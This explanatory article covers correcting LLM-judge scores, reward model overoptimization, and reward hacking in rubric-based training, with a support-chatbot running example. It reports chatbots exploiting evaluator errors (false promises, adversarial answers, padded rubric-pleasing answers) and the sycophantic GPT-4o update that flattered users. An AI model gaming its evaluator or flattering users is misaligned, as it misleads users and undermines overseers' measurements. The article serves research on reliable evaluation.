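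The condition doesn't hold in the running example, where the chatbot is right 50% of the time and the judge 80%. The company's factor of 1.6 is below two only because the judge isn't very good. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity would make each label worth about five. But if the chatbot improves until 90% of its answers are good, the company's judge will be right 88% of the time, the condition will hold, and each label will be worth only 1.3. The condition also holds, and limits the gain, when a new model is better than every available judge, which is when people would most like to save on labels.

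### Comparing two chatbots

Fiedler tested whether a company comparing two chatbots can safely measure the judge's error rates on one and apply them to both. The test used two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the corrections and the rest to test them, with the answer key in place of human labels.

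On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. It marked about 25% of Gemma's correct answers as wrong, compared with 1% of Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
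| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Fiedler calls the third row a sign reversal because the estimate puts the wrong chatbot ahead with high confidence. The raw scores already had the wrong chatbot ahead, and the correction made the error much larger. When both chatbots have the same error rates, the specificity terms in the formula cancel, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J (here −12.7/0.38, or about −33). A shared correction with a positive J therefore makes the lead look bigger but never changes which chatbot is ahead.

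Measuring the rates separately removed the false confidence, but dividing by 0.09 made the interval too wide to use. The tuned method gave the right winner, but its estimate of the lead was three times too high and its interval did not contain the true value. With the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, it overestimated the lead by almost as much. The corrections for both judges used the same labelled third of the questions, and the tuned method relies mostly on the labels when a judge is this poor, so an unlucky split is the most likely cause of both overestimates.

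*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for choosing between judges, while Fiedler uses it as a warning before correcting any scores. Someone comparing two chatbots should estimate the judge's J for each, and the difference between them, with intervals. In biology, the difference was −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13), a clear reason not to use the same correction for both.

A shared correction can be wrong even when this check gives an acceptable result. On mathematics, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma was 0.3 points ahead of Qwen, practically a tie, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. The tuned method put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

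A comparison can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores put Gemma at 72% and Qwen at 70%, but their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The judge overrated both by almost the same amount, so its estimate of the gap between them was nearly perfect. The gap alone would not have revealed that the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

These results come from four subjects, two judges and two modest models, so they don't show how often shared corrections fail. But checking whether sharing is safe requires the same labels that sharing was meant to make unnecessary. So if the support company replaces its chatbot, it should correct each version's score with that version's own labels.

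### When there are only a few labels

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers guidance, based on several million simulated tests, for researchers with fewer than 100 cases. It recommends at least 30 human labels for each chatbot or other condition being compared, and treats 15 as the minimum. That minimum is partly a convention, which Arawjo describes as loosely informed by the simulations.

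The method works with 30 labels, but the estimate won't be precise. With the company's judge, 30 labels give about as much precision as 48 labels would without it, and the margin of error is still about 14 points. That could be enough to detect that a new chatbot is much worse, but not that it is slightly worse.

Arawjo also suggests that a judge is worth using when ρ² is above 0.4, where the human labels give as much precision as about one and a half times as many would alone, and not worth using when ρ² is below 0.2. The company's judge falls just short of 0.4, at 0.375, but the company runs it anyway, so the extra precision takes no extra work. On the new product, ρ² is 0.19. With 200 of the 500 answers already labelled, the judge would add the equivalent of only about 26 labels, so the company may as well report the human figure alone.

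Scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with human labels. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding from uncorrected scores was highest when several common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90. When a judge makes little random error, a statistical test can easily detect a small consistent bias, which is then mistaken for a real difference. How often this happens depends on the biases in the simulation, so the exact peak doesn't matter much.

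Arawjo demonstrates the problem with 860 real essays on four topics that trained raters had scored about equally. Six LLM judges from different companies also scored the essays. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' average score agreed with human ratings at a weighted κ of 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement (weighted κ counts large disagreements as worse than small ones). A test on the uncorrected judge scores found a difference between topics so large that chance would rarely produce it (p = 0.0002). The human scores for all the essays gave p = 0.47, which is no evidence of a difference. The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points out of 5 and underrated another by 0.06.

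With prediction-powered inference, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random selections of essays to label, and 3.7% of them led to a false finding. Using only the human labels gave the same rate. The uncorrected scores would have given a false finding every time, because the judges' scores didn't depend on which essays people labelled.

A correction needs labels that were not used to build the judge. If the company rewrites the judge's instructions after reading its mistakes on the labelled answers, the judge will do better on those answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

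In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose another way to use scarce labels. They estimate the chatbot's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that best explain all the labels and verdicts. They restrict each error rate to a range that is plausible given the labelled cases, so that a few odd labels can't push the estimate to an extreme. They accept that this can introduce some bias in exchange for less random variation.

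They report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all cases alike. When their method also groups cases by the judge's confidence, they report an error up to about 30% lower than that of the best competing method. A 30% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error only about 16% smaller. That improvement may be worthwhile with 50 labels, but a company with a thousand can use the simpler method.

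### What a report should state

Fiedler and Arawjo both publish checklists for reporting scores from LLM judges. Put together and filled in for the support company, they would look like this:

| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| What the score estimates | Share of this month's 100,000 answers that trained raters would call good |
| Raw score | 60% |
| Corrected score | 50%, with a 95% interval of 47.5% to 52.5% |
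| Method | Tuned prediction-powered inference |
| Labels | 1,000 random answers from the same month, none used to build the judge |
| Raters | Who they were, how often they agreed, and how the company settled disputes |
| Judge | Exact model version, instructions and settings |
| Judge's error rates | Sensitivity 90% (87–92%), specificity 70% (66–74%), J 0.60 (0.55–0.65) |
| Value of the judge | ρ² of 0.375, so the labels are worth about 1,590 |
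| What the interval covers | Chance in which answers people labelled, but not mistakes by the raters |
| Known exceptions | New product: 50% good, from 200 human labels alone |

A report that compares two chatbots should give these figures for each, along with the difference in J and its interval, and state whether any labels were used for both scores. If both chatbots answered the same questions, the analysis should keep the two answers to each question together. A hard question tends to lower both scores, and that part of the variation cancels in the difference.

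If J is low or differs a lot between the chatbots, Fiedler advises weakening the claim. Trying several corrections and reporting only the one with the most favorable result would be worse than reporting no correction.

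## Using the evaluator as a training target

Once the support company can report its chatbot's quality correctly, it may want to use the evaluator to improve the chatbot. It could send customers the highest-scoring of several answers (best-of-n sampling) or train the chatbot to score well. Either way, the evaluator's mistakes then affect what customers read, and the error rates the company measured on ordinary answers may no longer apply.

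The company's judge passes 90% of good answers. Suppose it also passes 99% of one rare kind of bad answer, a long, confident one that never mentions the deadline. As long as only one answer in a thousand is like this, these answers barely affect the judge's specificity of 70%. But a chatbot trained to earn passes would pass more often by writing such answers than by writing good ones.

### Why the highest scorer tends to be overrated

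An evaluator's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose the chatbot writes four answers to a question about a faulty kettle, and a reward model scores them:

| Answer | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | +1.1 | 1.7 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.3 |

The reward model's errors average zero, but it gives C the highest score, which is 1.1 too high, even though two other answers are better. An answer can win because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and most win partly for both reasons.

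Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of this effect for a simple case. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When true quality and the evaluator's error have equal variances, on average half of a high score is error. Choosing from more answers still improves quality, but by less than the scores rise. True quality falls only if the errors are worse than this, for example if the evaluator greatly overrates a few unusual answers.

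Suppose one answer in a thousand promises the customer whatever she asked for. The reward model scores it 6, but its true quality is −2. Among the other answers, true quality and the reward model's error each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's score, no false promises | Winner's quality, no false promises | Winner's score, with false promises | Winner's quality, with false promises |
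|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 | −0.4 |

About one answer in 1,000 contains a false promise, and such an answer nearly always gets the highest score. Choosing the best of 16 answers works well because there is only a 1.6% chance that any of them contains a false promise. With 1,000 answers the chance is 63%, and the average score of the chosen answers keeps rising while their quality falls. The company's monthly check of 1,000 random answers would contain about one false promise, which is too few for anyone to notice the problem.

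### Measuring how far the chatbot has moved

To compare amounts of optimization, researchers measure how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. They use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = average, over the new chatbot's answers, of log(probability under the new chatbot / probability under the old one)

KL is 0 if nothing has changed. Suppose the old chatbot mentions the deadline in half of its answers, and the new one always mentions it but is otherwise the same. Each answer the new one gives is twice as likely as before, so KL is log 2, or 0.69. Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL of about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

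A KL value doesn't show whether a model has improved or got worse. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL of 6 isn't comparable between the two methods. They add that a small, well-aimed change could greatly alter a chatbot's behaviour while KL stays low.

### True quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as true quality. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used 90,000 of those to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a chatbot against each of these smaller models.

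The large model's score rose and then fell as the chatbot moved away from its starting point. With d = √KL, these formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: true gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β log d)

α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the gains shrink as the distance d grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

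Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because they chose these formulas after trying several.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so a chatbot could gain more before quality fell. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results, but going through the same ones four times didn't. A larger chatbot gained less because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

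These experiments leave out labelling errors, because the large model's labels were correct by definition. But human raters can favour answers that only look good, as Wen and colleagues found. A chatbot trained on human ratings can therefore exploit the raters' mistakes as well as the reward model's.

Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem. DPO and similar methods train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in quality when three such methods were used to train models to write summaries, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. Models allowed to move far from their starting point did best after about a quarter of the training data.

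### How much improvement the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling from a simplified model:

expected gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is the average improvement in true quality over the starting chatbot. σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If K is the smaller term, the chatbot can't move far enough from its starting point to use all the information in the labels. If the other term is smaller, moving further can't raise the maximum gain.

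The part about labels follows from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a given question. The model treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so the labels give no information about an answer that nobody compared. Choosing such an answer gains nothing on average, however highly the reward model scores it. The chatbot can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM answers. The best of N normally distributed values is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 in the formula allows for picking an uncompared answer, with a gain of zero.

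With p = 0.01, the labels set a ceiling of 3.26σ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.45σ for 1,000,000, so a hundred times as many labels raises the ceiling by about 37%. To benefit from the extra labels, the developer would also have to raise the allowed KL from about 5.3 to 9.9.

The strongest assumption is independence, because reward models are meant to generalize from compared answers to others. The model accounts for this generalization only crudely, through p. A company has no obvious way to measure p, so it can't use the formula to decide how much KL to allow. The model also assumes that true quality is normally distributed, but Aouad and colleagues plotted scores for four questions, and all four distributions were skewed. It fixes the pairs in advance, so the ceiling doesn't apply when a company labels new answers from its trained chatbot. The formula also predicts that gains level off,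 but Gao and colleagues saw them reverse.

Researchers trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 labels from a much larger one with 70 billion parameters. Each small model chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and the researchers recorded the highest true quality it reached. For the smallest model, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of labels, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. The curve explained 97.0% to 99.2% across all the tests with noiseless labels, and 94.7% to 96.3% when simulated noise changed about a third of the labels.

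A curve based on log M fit the smallest reward model's results about equally well, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is better than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues added labels by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each. Their results therefore show the value of covering more questions, not of labelling each one more thoroughly. They used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted an existing chatbot's answers instead of training one.

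### Limiting the damage

**A penalty for moving away.** Developers usually subtract a penalty from the evaluator's score during training:

reward = score − c × log(probability under the new chatbot / probability under the old one)

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty, which discourages the chatbot from moving far from its starting point, had much the same effect as stopping training early. The chatbot moved less, but its true quality at any given KL distance was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings. A penalty is easy to add, but it limits real improvements as well as mistakes.

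The developer can have people label the trained chatbot's own answers, then retrain the reward model on those labels. In the false promises example, a random sample of 100 answers would probably contain no false promises. If the reward model instead picked the highest-scoring answer from each of 100 batches of 1,000, about 63 of the 100 picks would contain one. Labeling those picks would give the developer plenty of examples of the reward model's worst mistake to use in retraining.

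Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k if a developer splits reinforcement learning into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds would raise the total gain from 3.4 to 4.8. They derived this result but did not test it, and they assumed that α and β stay the same in every round. Singh and colleagues found that judges improve when retrained on newer models' answers, which indirectly supports the prediction.

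**Several reward models.** Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined the scores of five reward models, known as an *ensemble*, in three ways. In this invented example, the last column subtracts half the variance of the five scores from their mean, which penalizes disagreement:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
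|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| False promise | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, −1.0 | 1.38 | −1.00 | 0.66 |

Four of the models overrated the false promise, so its mean score is higher than the correct answer's. The two cautious rules still rank the correct answer higher because one model did not overrate the false promise.

Coste and colleagues also used a larger reward model in place of human judges. With best-of-n, they saw no overoptimization under either cautious rule, even when they chose from 12,500 answers and had flipped a quarter of the training labels. With those noisy labels, optimizing the mean score eventually reduced quality. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty (c = 0.01) to avoid overoptimization. A single reward model needed c = 0.2, which lowered quality a lot.

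Results were less encouraging for reward models trained on human preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, starting from five language models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. The 25 models for each task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But on summaries and chatbot answers, two reward models built from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of sixteen answers was best.

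Ensembles of reward models built from different language models resisted overoptimization better than ensembles built from a single language model, and both did better than individual reward models. But all members of an ensemble shared some errors. Optimizing for factual consistency made summaries too short, optimizing for quality made them too long, and the chatbot overused formulaic layouts.

Coste and colleagues' labels probably explain part of the difference. Apart from random flips, the labels came from the same model that they used to measure true quality, so the five reward models had no consistent human bias to learn. Reward models trained on people's choices can all learn people's preference for long answers, and then even the lowest of five scores for a long answer will be too high.

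Training several language models from scratch is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper substitutes, such as putting several output layers on one shared model or averaging the weights of several reward models. Ensemble members that share more of their network are likely to share more errors, so the cheaper methods may offer less protection.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave one reward model two output layers in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026). One layer learned from ordinary comparisons, and the other predicted ratings of separate qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. The researchers then optimized a chatbot against this model, using questions from a different collection than the reward model's training data.

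With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the new method kept true quality rising under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. An older method that scores length separately failed in reinforcement learning, and one that trains the reward model to generate text as well as score it failed with best-of-n. But with 7 billion parameters, even an ordinary reward model showed no clear overoptimization on the unfamiliar questions, though the new method still did better. Best-of-n chose from at most 405 answers, a much milder test than the 12,500 used by Coste and colleagues. The larger reward model and the model that measured true quality were both built from versions of Mistral-7B, so they may share errors.

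A cautious ensemble with a small KL penalty has the best experimental support of these remedies. Fresh labels have less support, but only they can correct an error that every reward model learned from the old labels.

### Training against LLM judges and rubrics

Developers also train chatbots on verdicts from LLM judges that follow rubrics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. It uses the term *reward hacking*, which commonly means exploiting an evaluator's errors, for training that increases the bias.

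*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured this on medical and science questions. Each question had its own list of criteria, and either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) decided which ones the chatbot's answer met. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but were not used in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured what share all three checkers rejected.

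| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates cover only new passes, so they might rise somewhat even without exploitation. If the chatbot makes the easy improvements early, random mistakes by the judge will form a larger share of the later passes. But results on the medical benchmark HealthBench suggest that the chatbot trained with the weak judge did get worse. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the chatbot trained with the strong judge was still rising at the end.

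A test before training would have revealed little of this. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the checkers on 83% of the medical criteria, and only 10% of its verdicts were wrong passes. Most of its wrong passes during training were simple mistakes. It accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited answers with claims they didn't contain, or passed answers that were merely on the right topic. The mix of mistakes hardly changed as training went on, so the chatbot seems to have increasingly exploited the same few weaknesses.

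Even a judge that applies its rubric perfectly can't penalize a fault the rubric leaves out. After a chatbot was trained with the strong judge, LLM judges that used the rubric preferred it to the original, but LLM judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained chatbot's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Because the judges were LLMs, this is weaker evidence than a comparison by doctors would be, but a rubric that mostly lists things to include will encourage long answers.

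Checking a trained model with a separate, stronger judge may not be enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that chatbots trained against judges that reason before answering did well with the stronger judge by learning to write adversarial answers. These answers also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a common chatbot benchmark.

Several 2026 papers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step, and finds that dropping 30–50% works best. All answers to the same question are still scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that keeps adding rules against new tricks the chatbot discovers during training. It also describes a system that combines a rubric with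 running the code, so that code that looks right but doesn't work gets no reward. The support company could similarly give no reward to any answer that fails its automatic check of return deadlines.

A judge can also be accurate but give the chatbot little to learn from. GRPO, the training method Mahmoud and colleagues used, has the chatbot write several answers to a question and trains it on the differences in their rewards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge gives two answers the same reward. The company's pass-or-fail judge would give the same reward to both answers in 52% of random pairs now, and in 73% if 90% of the chatbot's answers were good. At that point, more than half of the answers it failed would be good, so the remaining differences in reward would be very noisy. A judge that scores several criteria would produce fewer ties.

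### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

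OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

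Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it. None of the evaluations in its release process specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

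The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A chatbot that learns to earn approval in training will probably earn it in the test too. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their unease, though vague, was stronger evidence than it seemed. Testing the chatbot on a few hundred conversations in which users proposed bad ideas might have quantified their concern.

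OpenAI published no measurements of quality during training, so readers can't tell whether the update had passed a peak like the one in Gao and colleagues' curves. OpenAI also didn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from the effects of the other changes. It has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

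### When to stop training

The training score can't tell the company when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at or near the end of training, even when the checkers' scores had peaked much earlier. The company needs to track other things:

| What to track | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| People's verdicts on the newest answers | They stop improving while the training score rises |
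| Several reward models' rankings of the newest answers | They diverge, as they did during Eisenstein and colleagues' training |
| New passes, rechecked by a stronger judge | It rejects a growing share |
| Length, layout, stock phrases and agreement with the customer | Any of them changes steadily without a reason |
| KL | It keeps growing while people see no improvement |

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that doesn't need another judge. The chatbot writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the researchers compare the log-probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the chatbot learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the checkers' scores peaked. The signal takes little compute, but four runs with one small model aren't enough to justify relying on it alone.

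The company should write its stopping rule before training begins. It could save a version of the chatbot at regular intervals and have people compare its answers to 400 new questions with those of the best version so far. These raters shouldn't know which version wrote which answer, and they should have the returns policy open, or the chatbot may learn to persuade them. If they prefer the new version at least 55% of the time, it becomes the best version. If two versions in a row fall short, the company stops training and keeps the best one, whatever the training score. It should also reject any version that does worse on privacy violations, false promises or sycophancy, even if people prefer its answers overall.

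A version that people truly prefer 55% of the time would fail this comparison about half the time, so one failure isn't enough reason to stop. The version chosen as best also tends to look better than it is. If ten versions were equally good and people labelled 200 answers from each, the top scorer would look about five percentage points better than it really was. The company should label a new random sample of the chosen version's answers before reporting any improvement, and use the same labels to remeasure the judge's error rates.
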